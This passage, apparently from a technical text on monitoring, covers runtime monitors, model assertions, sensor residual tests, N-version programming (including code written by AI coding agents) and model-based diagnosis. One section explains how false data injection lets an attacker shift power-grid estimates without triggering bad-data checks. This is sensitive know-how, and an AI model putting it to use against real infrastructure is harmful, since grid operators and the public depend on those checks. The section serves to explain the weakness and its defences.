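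### Monitors for aircraft and spacecraft

NASA has developed tools that put such monitors on real vehicles. Copilot translates rules into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and samples the system's variables at regular intervals, so it misses a value that goes wrong and recovers between two samples. R2U2, short for Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit, can run on a separate programmable chip and read the data that pass between a vehicle's components, without changes to the flight software. This arrangement misses errors that stay inside the component where they arose.

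Software health management is a broader programme. In *Software health management*, Srivastava and Schumann (2013) start from jet engines, which engineers test thoroughly but still monitor in service, estimating how long the parts will last. Software of similar importance is tested but has few safeguards afterwards. Srivastava and Schumann propose four tasks for software in service: detecting anomalies, diagnosing their cause, predicting how the problem will develop, and mitigating it. Prediction most clearly distinguishes the programme from fault tolerance and most runtime verification, which respond to errors that have already occurred.

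In *The Case for Software Health Management*, Srivastava and Schumann use the Mars rover Spirit to illustrate prediction. On its 18th Martian day, the rover began to restart more than 60 times a day because the memory that held its files had filled up and the start-up process failed when it tried to read them. A ten-day test during the flight to Mars had not revealed the problem. A check for failed start-ups would have detected it too late, but a monitor that tracked how fast the memory was filling could have given a warning days earlier.

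Another of their cases involves a contradiction that developed over time. In June 1999, two Boeing 747s came within 600 feet of each other over China. Damaged circuitry had given the collision avoidance system on a Korean Air cargo jet a false altitude for the other aircraft, which was flying 2,000 feet above. The system showed traffic 400 feet below and instructed the pilot to climb. As he climbed, the displayed gap shrank to zero and then grew. When an aircraft climbs away from level traffic below it, the gap should widen from the start. A check for this would have flagged the readings, although it could not have proved them false, because the other aircraft might have been climbing faster. The system's logic worked correctly on false data, so a monitor that checked only whether the system followed its own rules would not have detected the error.

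Srivastava and Schumann also describe an Airbus A380 whose engine exploded in flight. The pilots had to sort through hundreds of diagnostic messages, some of which contradicted each other. One message suggested pumping fuel to rebalance the aircraft, but the pumps did not work because hydraulic power was gone. A health management system that reasons across subsystems would have withheld that message. These cases show why the approach is appealing but do not measure its benefit, and Srivastava and Schumann do not claim that it would certainly have resolved all of them.

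### Learned components and the guards around them

All these rules require someone to state what correct behaviour is. For a component that learned its behaviour from data, there may be no full statement. For example, nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) argue that perhaps the main reason engineers use machine learning is that they can't express the desired behaviour as explicit logic.

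An engineer can still set limits on what the whole system does. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the components that enforce such limits guards. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check this without relying on learned components, which engineers trust least, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft strays. The guard does not detect bad decisions that keep the aircraft inside the block.

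A self-driving car is harder to guard because a safe action depends on where other road users are, which the car usually learns from learned software. If this software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is also missing from the guard's model of the world, so a dangerous action passes the check. The state is wrong but consistent, as it was with the two stuck sensors on the tank.

A guard can instead use its own simple sensing, as automatic emergency brakes do. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections. With better perception, a guard could detect hazards earlier and brake less abruptly, but that would again require learned software, whose accuracy nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

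### Model assertions

Engineers who can't define every correct output can often recognise particular outputs as wrong. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), Kang, Raghavan and colleagues turn this knowledge into short programs called model assertions. A model assertion examines the inputs and outputs of one or more learned models and returns a score, which is zero if it finds no problem and higher for more severe problems.

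Their best-known example checks object detection in video. Many object detectors learn from still photographs and process each frame separately, so they may miss a parked car in one frame and detect it again in the next. To catch this, the developer supplies a time limit *T* and a function that identifies each detected object across frames. By default, an object may appear or disappear at most once within *T* seconds, so one that appears, disappears and appears again in that time breaks the rule. Because the window is limited to *T* seconds, the monitor flags the error soon after it occurs.

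Kang and colleagues drew 50 random alerts from each of six assertions and checked by hand whether the model had made a mistake. Precision is the percentage of alerts that were correct.

| Assertion | Condition that triggers an alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News | A TV presenter's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 100% |
| ECG | The heart-rhythm label switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
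| Multibox | Three vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections do not match | 98% |
| Flicker | An object vanishes and reappears | 96% |
| Appear | An object appears only briefly | 88% |

Every "flicker" and "appear" alert was caused by a real error. But in 2 of the 50 cases for "flicker" and 6 of the 50 for "appear", the only error was in the function that matched objects between frames, and the detector was right. A supervisor who blamed the detector for every alert would sometimes fix the wrong part.

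The assertions also caught errors that the model made with high confidence, which the more common monitors that flag uncertain outputs would miss. Some of the errors that the video assertions caught ranked around the 94th percentile of all detections by confidence. Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code.

There are still reasons for caution about the precision figures. Although all 50 sampled alerts were correct, the true share of false alarms could be as high as about 6%. The television recordings came from a set already known to be problematic. The perfect score on heart rhythms is probably due partly to the medical guideline behind the rule. The guideline requires at least 30 seconds of signal before a diagnosis, so a quicker switch is almost by definition an error.

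Precision also depends on how often the model errs. The "flicker" assertion produced 48 correct alerts for every 2 false ones. If a better detector flickered a tenth as often and false alerts stayed as common, the assertion would produce 4.8 correct alerts for every 2 false ones, and its precision would fall to about 71%. An assertion that worked well on a detector from 2020 may therefore annoy the supervisor of a better one with false alerts.

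Precision also doesn't measure how many errors the assertions miss. Assertions that look for flickering or changes of class miss errors that stay the same in every frame, such as a car that is never detected or a lorry that is always labelled as a car. The paper's sample code for comparing sensors looks for lidar detections without a matching camera detection, but not the reverse, so it would ignore a pedestrian whom only the camera detected. Kang and colleagues also could not use the flicker rule on one set of driving data, because the recordings had only two frames a second.

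Model assertions can help correct errors as well as detect them. When a car vanishes for one frame, software can infer its position from the neighbouring frames and use the result as a training example. Kang and colleagues retrained a video detector on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered "flicker", and its score on a standard measure of accuracy rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. When an object's label changes, the default correction is the label it received most often. That works if the model is usually right. In the Tempe crash, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a majority vote would have produced a consistent but wrong label.

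### Explanations that contradict each other

A model assertion can detect that two subsystems disagree, but not which one to believe. In *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, Gilpin tries to settle such disagreements by comparing the reasons behind each output. Each subsystem of a vehicle has its own monitor, which checks the subsystem's output against commonsense facts and rules and produces an explanation of why the output is reasonable or not. For example, it is reasonable for a person to cross the street but not for a street light, because heavy inanimate objects do not move by themselves.

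A second program, the synthesizer, then looks for conflicts between the explanations and resolves them by a fixed order of priorities: passenger safety, passengers' perceived safety, their comfort, and efficiency. It works backwards from each priority to the facts that must be true for that priority to be met. For passengers to be safe, the vehicle must be moving steadily and there must be no threatening object. An object counts as a threat if it is large, nearby and moving.

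Gilpin tested this on a simulated accident modelled on the Tempe crash, running it three times to check that the results were consistent. The camera system's label for the pedestrian kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Its monitor flagged this as unreasonable because the three have little in common except that they can be in the same place. The lidar detected a large moving object, which its monitor classed as reasonable, and data from the vehicle's own controls showed fast, straight travel. The synthesizer discounted the camera, relied on the lidar, and recommended slowing down and veering because the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. A supervisor would receive a judgment about which subsystem to distrust and why.

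The simulation was easier than the real accident because in Tempe the changing labels came from the lidar. The same kind of monitor would presumably have found those labels unreasonable, but the test does not show what the synthesizer would then have relied on. Gilpin wrote the rules by hand, and they have gaps. For example, a broken-down lorry in the car's lane is large and nearby but not moving, so it is not a threat by the definition above. She also acknowledges that several conflicting explanations may all seem reasonable. In such cases, she suggests simulating what would happen if the vehicle acted on each one and rejecting the beliefs that lead to danger.

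## Comparing sensors and redundant programs

When several sensors measure the same thing, a system can use arithmetic to resolve some of the conflicts that Gilpin's synthesizer resolves with hand-written rules. It combines the readings into a best estimate and checks how far each reading is from that estimate. Engineers have applied a similar idea to software by running several programs written to the same specification and comparing their outputs. Both methods fail when most of the sensors or programs are wrong in the same way.

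### The residual test

Suppose a system uses *m* sensors to work out *n* unknown quantities, and *m* is larger than *n*. In the notation of Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, the measurement model is

*z* = *Hx* + *e*,

where *z* is the list of readings, *x* the list of unknown quantities and *e* the list of measurement errors. *H* is a table of numbers with one row per sensor, which gives the reading that a perfect sensor would produce. For example, if two pipes carry flows *x*₁ and *x*₂ into a third, a meter on the third pipe should read *x*₁ + *x*₂, so its row is (1, 1).

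The least-squares estimate *x̂* is the value of *x* that minimises the total squared difference between the actual and predicted readings, with more weight on the more precise sensors. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of sensor *i*'s error, and let *W* be a table with the values 1/σᵢ² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*.

The residuals are the differences that remain, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*. The test divides each residual by its sensor's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up:

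*J* = Σ (*r*ᵢ / σᵢ)².

If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, *J* follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings beyond the minimum needed to determine the unknowns. The engineer chooses an acceptable false alarm rate, say 1% of checks, and looks up the threshold that *J* exceeds at that rate when every sensor is healthy. The software raises an alert if *J* is above the threshold.

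For example, suppose three gauges measure the pressure in one pipe, each with an error standard deviation of 1 kilopascal. The pressure is the only unknown, so each row of *H* is 1, and the estimate is the average reading, 103.67 kilopascals.

| Gauge | Reading | Residual | Squared residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −3.67 | 13.44 | −4.5 |
| B | 101 | −2.67 | 7.11 | −3.3 |
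| C | 110 | 6.33 | 40.11 | 7.8 |

The squared residuals sum to about 60.7. With two degrees of freedom the 1% threshold is 9.21, so something is clearly wrong.

Gauge C's reading has shifted the average towards it, which makes the residuals of A and B look bad too. To compare the gauges fairly, the software divides each residual by the standard deviation it would have if all the gauges were healthy. Here that is √(2/3), or about 0.82, because each reading contributes a third of the average. Gauge C has the largest normalised residual, so the software removes its reading and repeats the test, a procedure that dates from 1970. A and B alone give an estimate of 100.5 and a *J* of 0.5, far below the threshold of 6.63 for one degree of freedom. The alert can therefore name gauge C as the suspect and give the supervisor 100.5 as the pressure.

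This reasoning assumes that A and B did not fail together. If they share a failing power supply and the true pressure is 110, the same arithmetic would lead the software to discard the only accurate gauge. Liu and colleagues describe more elaborate methods that test groups of suspect sensors, but all begin by checking whether the residuals are too large.

With only two gauges, the software can't identify which one is faulty. Readings of 100 and 110 give an estimate of 105 and residuals of −5 and +5. *J* is 50, which shows that the gauges disagree, but the normalised residuals are −7.1 and +7.1. Two equally precise gauges always produce residuals of the same size, so the software can only report that they disagree. An alert on the Boeing 737 MAX was meant to do this for its two angle-of-attack sensors.

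The equations that describe a machine can take the place of a second sensor of the same kind by predicting what the machine's sensors should read. Momtaz and Chatterjee, in *Robust and Reliable Error Detection and Correction for Autonomous Systems*, use this method on a motor and a quadcopter, with checks whose value stays near zero in normal operation. The quadcopter has separate checks for the whole system, the control program and the motors. When the researchers injected a brief fault into the control program, the checks on the whole system and the control program detected it, which narrowed down its location. The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates.

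### Thresholds, delay and slow drift

If the software tests the gauges once a minute, a false alarm rate of 1% produces about 14 false alarms a day. With two degrees of freedom, the threshold for a false alarm probability α is −2 ln α. Limiting false alarms to one a year, or one in 525,600 checks, requires a threshold of 26.3.

The higher threshold makes the test less sensitive. If gauge C is wrong by *d* and there are no other errors, *J* is 2*d*²/3. An error of up to 3.7 kilopascals passes the 1% test, and one of up to 6.3 kilopascals passes the test with the higher threshold. The higher threshold also lengthens the detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and the alert, because a slowly drifting gauge takes longer to reach the larger error.

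A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, handles small persistent errors better because it remembers earlier checks. Let *u* be gauge C's normalised residual at each check. The software keeps a running total *S* and updates it by the rule

new *S* = the larger of 0 and (old *S* + *u* − *k*),

and it raises an alert when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. While the gauge is healthy, *u* averages zero, so subtracting the allowance *k* keeps bringing the total back to zero. If *u* averages more than *k*, the excess accumulates.

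Suppose *k* is 0.5, *h* is 10, and gauge C begins to read about 1.2 kilopascals too high, which raises the average of *u* from 0 to 1. By a standard approximation, the cumulative sum test detects this error after about 20 minutes on average. With an accurate gauge, it raises a false alarm about once every 98 days. A test that checks each value of *u* separately would need a threshold of about 4.3 to match that false alarm rate, and would take about 40 hours on average to detect the same error. If the gauge instead drifts upwards by 1.2 kilopascals a day, the cumulative sum test typically detects the drift in about half a day, and the separate checks take about a day and a half.

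These figures assume that a gauge's errors are independent from one minute to the next. Real gauges may read slightly high for hours when the weather is warm, which would cause many more false alarms unless the engineer raises *k* or *h*. The cumulative sum can also be slower to detect large faults. Gauge C's residual of 7.8 triggers the single-check test at once, but the cumulative sum takes two checks to pass 10. Running both tests makes sense, with a second cumulative sum for readings that drift downwards.

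### Errors that leave no residual

Suppose all three readings rise by 10, to 110, 111 and 120. The estimate also rises by 10, to 113.67, so the residuals are still −3.67, −2.67 and 6.33. The test again flags gauge C and passes the other two, although both are now 10 too high. A cumulative sum doesn't help because the residuals it adds up haven't changed.

This happens for any set of errors *a* that has the form *a* = *Hc*, where *c* is any list of changes to the unknown quantities. The false readings are *z* + *Hc*. Least squares attributes the whole change to the unknowns, so the estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the residuals become

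(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*,

which are the original ones. In the example, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is 10. No change to the threshold can expose the error, because the false readings are exactly what healthy sensors would report if the world were different. A technician can cause this by accident, by calibrating all three gauges against the same faulty reference.

"False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids", a 2009 report by Liu and colleagues, showed that an attacker could falsify an electricity grid's meter readings without triggering the checks for bad data. Grid control centres use least squares to estimate the state of the network from these readings, and a state estimator that was not working properly contributed to the North American blackout of 2003. The estimated state consists of voltage angles, which determine how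 power flows between the points where lines meet. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the largest of which had 300 such points and 1,122 meters.

In every grid, an attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four to create an undetectable error somewhere in the estimate. Four were enough because each voltage angle affects only nearby readings. In the largest grid, a computer found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second. Injecting a chosen error into one chosen voltage angle in that grid took at most 27 meters, or fewer than 40 if every other estimate had to stay the same. An attacker limited to a random 30% of the meters had about a 60% chance of finding an undetectable attack on the largest grid, and about a 10% chance on a grid with 118 points.

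The attack would be difficult to carry out in practice. The attacker needs to know *H*, which depends on the grid's current connections and changes with maintenance and equipment outages. Normally only the control centre has this information. Many meters are also in physically protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something odd. The simulations used a linear approximation that becomes inaccurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues therefore present the attack as a weakness in the test and leave open how it would affect a real grid.

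An attack does not have to satisfy *a* = *Hc* exactly. Sensors have some natural error, so the attacker can add a little more and stay below the threshold. This gives the attacker limited influence even where the available meters do not permit a perfect attack. A cumulative-sum test might expose such an attack if it kept pushing the residuals in one direction.

The most direct defence is to secure some of the meters. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always construct an undetectable attack, so defenders must secure at least *n*. With the three gauges, securing one is enough, because a false shift in the other two would make them disagree with it. But the largest test grid would need roughly 300 secure meters, and those meters alone would have to determine every unknown.

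Another approach, which Liu and colleagues credit to Kosut and others, uses knowledge of which states are likely. It could catch an estimate that is unusual for the time of day, but probably not a false estimate that looks ordinary. Engineers have also proposed changing the electrical properties of some lines at unpredictable times, so that the attacker's copy of *H* becomes outdated. This requires suitable equipment on the lines, and an attacker who can see enough readings may be able to work out the new *H*.

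### Voting between programs

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming, which compares programs much as the residual test compares sensors. Separate teams write *N* programs from the same specification. The programs run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter selects the answer that most of them give. Unlike a recovery block, N-version programming needs no acceptance test for each result.

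As with sensors, comparing two versions of a program can reveal a disagreement but not which version is wrong. That may be enough if the system has a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself after a delay, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

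A system that takes a majority vote among three versions of a program can continue after one fails. If each version fails on a small fraction *p* of inputs, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three fail on about 3*p*² of inputs. If *p* is one in a thousand, the vote fails on about three inputs in a million. That estimate depends on independence, but Knight and Leveson suspected that people who solve the same difficult problem tend to make the same mistakes.

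### The Knight-Leveson experiment

To test this, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the radar-based interceptor program that Leveson and others later used in their experiment on self-checks. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions. Each student received 15 examples with correct outputs, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set of tests so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from every program.

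Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Each run produced 241 true-or-false outputs, and the program failed that run if any of them was wrong. If unusual radar events occur every ten minutes, a million of them correspond to about 20 years of operation.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repetition. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above the expected one, so Knight and Leveson rejected the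 hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The students' backgrounds don't seem to explain the result, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification either, which they had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. About half of the 45 faults they found involved two or more programs, and these shared faults tended to be more obscure than the others. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed on 231 inputs and another failed on 37. The first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

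However, programs with the same fault do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. This fault caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but more than one program failed on the same input only eight times.

Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of roughly 17, from an average of about 700 inputs in a million for a single version to about 40 for a vote between three. An engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have predicted, from their individual failure counts, about one failure in a million for the average trio, which is too low by a factor of about 40.

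### The dispute over the experiment

Avižienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length, then answer them, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The account of the objections below comes from that reply.

The critics said that the students had used a casual development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, the critics had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that their own programs failed far less often than the programs in those of the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also pointed out that counting identical faults doesn't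 test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same difficult input.

This second reply seems decisive to me, because a voter compares only outputs. It also had experimental support. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, which used a development method close to the critics' own. According to Knight and Leveson, these programs did not fail independently either. Voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

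Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that matters more to a supervisor. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as a failure whenever most versions failed, even if they gave different wrong answers. The voter can raise an alert when the wrong answers differ, because there is no majority, but not when they are identical. Knight and Leveson responded that a system that produces no output has failed too, which is true but ignores the value of the alert. Their stronger response was that they had repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 outputs and got the same results. An output that can only be true or false has only one wrong value, so when most versions get it wrong, they agree and the voter raises no alert.

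Knight and Leveson objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, such as the US aviation standard of at most one critical failure in a billion hours, but they did not conclude that voting is useless. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* adds that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability. At that rate, one computer would have to be tested for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years, to produce a single expected failure.

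The sample was also narrow. The programs were only a few hundred lines long, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and there was just one application.

### Versions written by language models

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight-Leveson experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

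Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. The published counts imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, so any trio that included two of these programs also failed on those inputs. The group included programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

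Ron and colleagues nevertheless call their results the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a vote among three failed 131 times on average across all 17,296 possible trios. But one program failed 10,469 times, and the other 47 averaged only about 173 failures. Much of the improvement therefore comes from outvoting one bad program. Voting is still useful because nobody knows in advance which program will be bad, but better acceptance tests might have caught it with less effort. The share with no failures rose less, from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios.

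A single specification can't show whether this pattern is general. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models, mostly small or older ones, on 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Voting among five of the remaining programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was 24%. Programs were even more likely to fail together on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows.

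Asking a model for an unconventional solution barely changed how often programs failed on the same inputs, and changing the programming language had only a modest effect. Combining different models helped most, especially when the models were stronger. A team that wants useful disagreements should therefore use several models and measure how often their programs fail together. It should also send every disagreement to the supervisor, even when the majority answer lets the system continue, because an outvoted program may be the only one that is right.

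## Finding the faulty part from a contradiction

A supervisor who learns that two programs or two sensors disagree still has to find out which part is at fault. Consistency-based diagnosis, a general method for this, starts from a description of how each part should behave and works out which faulty parts would explain what the system actually did. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gave the method its logical foundation. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described the General Diagnostic Engine, a working program tested on digital circuits.

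### Conflicts and minimal diagnoses

The reasoning starts by assuming that every component works. If the observations contradict a prediction made on this assumption, at least one of the components the prediction relies on must be faulty. A set of components that cannot all be working is called a conflict. In the tank with the closed valve, the prediction of a steady level relies on the valve, its position sensor and the level gauge, so if the gauge reading falls, those three form a conflict.

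Reiter defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {*c* works, for every component *c* outside Δ}

is consistent. SD is the description of the system, and OBS is the set of observations. "Minimal" means that the contradiction returns if any component is taken out of Δ. It does not mean that Δ has the fewest possible members, so a set of two components can be minimal even when a single component would also explain the observations.

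Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets of components that include at least one from every conflict. If a set includes none of a conflict's components, we are still assuming that all of them work, so the contradiction remains. If it includes at least one from every conflict, the components outside the set contain no complete conflict, so assuming that they work produces no contradiction.

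### A circuit with three multipliers and two adders

The standard example is a circuit with five inputs: A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3. Three multipliers, M1 to M3, feed two adders, A1 and A2.

| Component | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

A technician measures the two outputs and finds that F is 10 and G is 12. The prediction that F would be 12 relied on M1, M2 and A1, so {M1, M2, A1} is a conflict.

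G has the expected value, but it contradicts another prediction. If M1 works, X is 6. If A1 also works, Y must be 4, because F is 10. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G should be 4 + 6 = 10. The measured value of G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is also a conflict. M2 is not in it because this calculation doesn't use M2.

De Kleer and Williams build the diagnoses one conflict at a time. The conflict {M1, M2, A1} gives three candidates, {M1}, {M2} and {A1}. M1 and A1 also belong to the other conflict, so they survive. M2 does not, so the program extends it with each member of that conflict in turn, which gives {M2, M1}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A1} and {M2, A2}. It discards {M2, M1} and {M2, A1}, since M1 or A1 alone is enough. Four minimal diagnoses remain:

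| Diagnosis | What would have gone wrong | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 gives 4 instead of 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | A1 adds 6 and 6 and gives 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 gives 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and gives 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

### Choosing the next measurement

The last three columns show what a technician would find inside the circuit under each diagnosis. If every component has a 1% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, {M1} and {A1} each have a probability of about 48%, and {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} about 0.5% each. Larger combinations that include M1 or A1 make up most of the rest. X is the best place to measure because it is the only point where the expected value differs between the two most likely diagnoses.

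De Kleer and Williams turn this intuition into a calculation. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The program estimates how far each possible measurement would reduce the entropy on average, and recommends the one that reduces it most. If every candidate predicts a value for the measurement, the expected reduction equals the entropy of the reading itself, so the most useful reading is the one that is hardest to predict. In the circuit, measuring X would reduce the entropy by 0.72 on average, compared with 0.06 for Y and 0.03 for Z.

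The program looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation. It also assumes that every measurement takes the same effort, which is reasonable when probing a circuit board but less so when one gauge is in the control room and another is at the top of a tower.

If X turns out to be 6, {M1} is no longer a diagnosis, and the probability of {A1} alone rises to 94%. De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when a candidate reaches a threshold such as 90%, or a higher one if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. But this can mislead, as in their own worked example, where M2 gives a result that is 2 too low and A2 one that is 2 too high, so the two errors cancel at G. A technician who stopped at 90% would replace A1, which works, and discover the mistake when F was still 10. Two more measurements, Y = 4 and Z = 6, raise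 the probability of {M2, A2} to 97%.

The threshold is defensible, since {M2, A2} had a probability of only about 1% when {A1} reached 94%. But it means an alert should list the unlikely diagnoses as well as the leading one, so the supervisor knows where to look if the first repair fails.

### The number of candidates

Each of the five components is either working or faulty, which gives 32 combinations, and 27 of these are still possible after the measurements of F and G. The four minimal diagnoses summarise all 27, because treating more components as faulty never brings the contradiction back. With 50 components there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but only about 21,000 of them involve three faults or fewer. De Kleer and Williams report that the work usually grows with the square or cube of the number of components, since one, two or three faults can explain most symptoms. In the worst case,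 however, even the number of minimal diagnoses grows exponentially.

One remedy is to generate candidates in order of probability and stop when they become much less likely than the first. Another is to treat a group of components as a single module and look inside it only if it appears in a conflict. Because conflicts and diagnoses determine each other, Stern, Kalech and colleagues alternate between searching for one and for the other. In the circuit, for example, the minimal sets that share a component with each of the four diagnoses are {M1, M2, A1} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}, which are the original conflicts.

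The program can be useful without finding every conflict, because a missed conflict leaves extra candidates on the list but never removes the right one. This matters because Reiter's theory allows descriptions in first-order logic, for which no procedure can always decide whether a set of statements is consistent. Such procedures do exist for switching circuits and systems described by linear equations.

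The components do not have to be physical. *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* lists applications to web services, type errors in programs, and spreadsheets. In a spreadsheet, the formulas take the place of the multipliers and adders.

### Wrong models and intermittent faults

Consistency-based diagnosis needs a model of how each part works but not of how it breaks, so it can detect kinds of fault that nobody has seen before. But because it doesn't limit how a faulty part can behave, it can propose a diagnosis that an engineer would dismiss as physically impossible. SOPHIE, an earlier program that de Kleer and Williams discuss, had a list of the ways each component could fail. If none of them explained the symptoms, SOPHIE treated the component as working. This leaves fewer suspects, but it rules out the faulty component if it failed in a way that isn't on the list.

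A component missing from the description causes a different kind of mistake. If the leaking tank has a hole and the description does not include the tank's wall as a part that can fail, the program will suspect the valve, the position sensor and the level gauge, even though all three work. In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis exists only if the observations are consistent with the description itself. Once a technician has confirmed that all three suspects work, no diagnosis is left, and the supervisor can conclude that the description is wrong.

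Including the right parts in the model can also correct an error in the residual test. If pressure gauges A, B and C read 100, 101 and 110, that test rejects C. Suppose A and B share a power supply P, C has its own, and small differences count as agreement. A and B can each be right only if P works, so the conflicts are {A, P, C} and {B, P, C}. The minimal diagnoses are {C}, {P} and {A, B}. A failed power supply is now as simple an explanation as a failed gauge, and a voltmeter can show whether P has failed.

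Intermittent faults are harder to diagnose. De Kleer and Williams assume that a measured value stays the same. Suppose M1 outputs 4 when the technician measures F but has recovered by the time she measures X. X is then 6, and the program calculates a 94% probability that A1 is faulty, although A1 has worked throughout. A system that records all its values at the same moment avoids this error, because the record would show X at 4. But it needs a sensor at every point that might matter.

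### Livingstone and the Remote Agent

In May 1999, a diagnosis program called Livingstone flew on Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technology. Williams had developed the approach further with Pandurang Nayak. Livingstone was part of the Remote Agent, software that controlled the spacecraft without step-by-step instructions from Earth. Its planner drew up a schedule, its executive carried it out by issuing commands, and Livingstone inferred the spacecraft's state from those commands and from monitoring data (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). When something failed, Livingstone could recommend a recovery action to the executive.

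The team tested this with simulated failures, including a camera switch stuck on, a communication failure on a data bus and a thruster valve stuck closed. The Remote Agent could not turn the camera off with the switch stuck, so the planner made a new schedule that left the camera on. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, the experiment achieved all its goals in two periods of 29 and 6 hours. But the team had chosen and rehearsed the failures, so the result is weak evidence of how Livingstone would have handled an unexpected fault.

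An unexpected fault occurred in the Remote Agent itself. The experiment began on the morning of Monday 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the ground team realised that the Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop as planned. The executive was stuck, but the spacecraft and the rest of the Remote Agent were healthy. Livingstone's task was to infer the state of the spacecraft, so people had to diagnose the executive.

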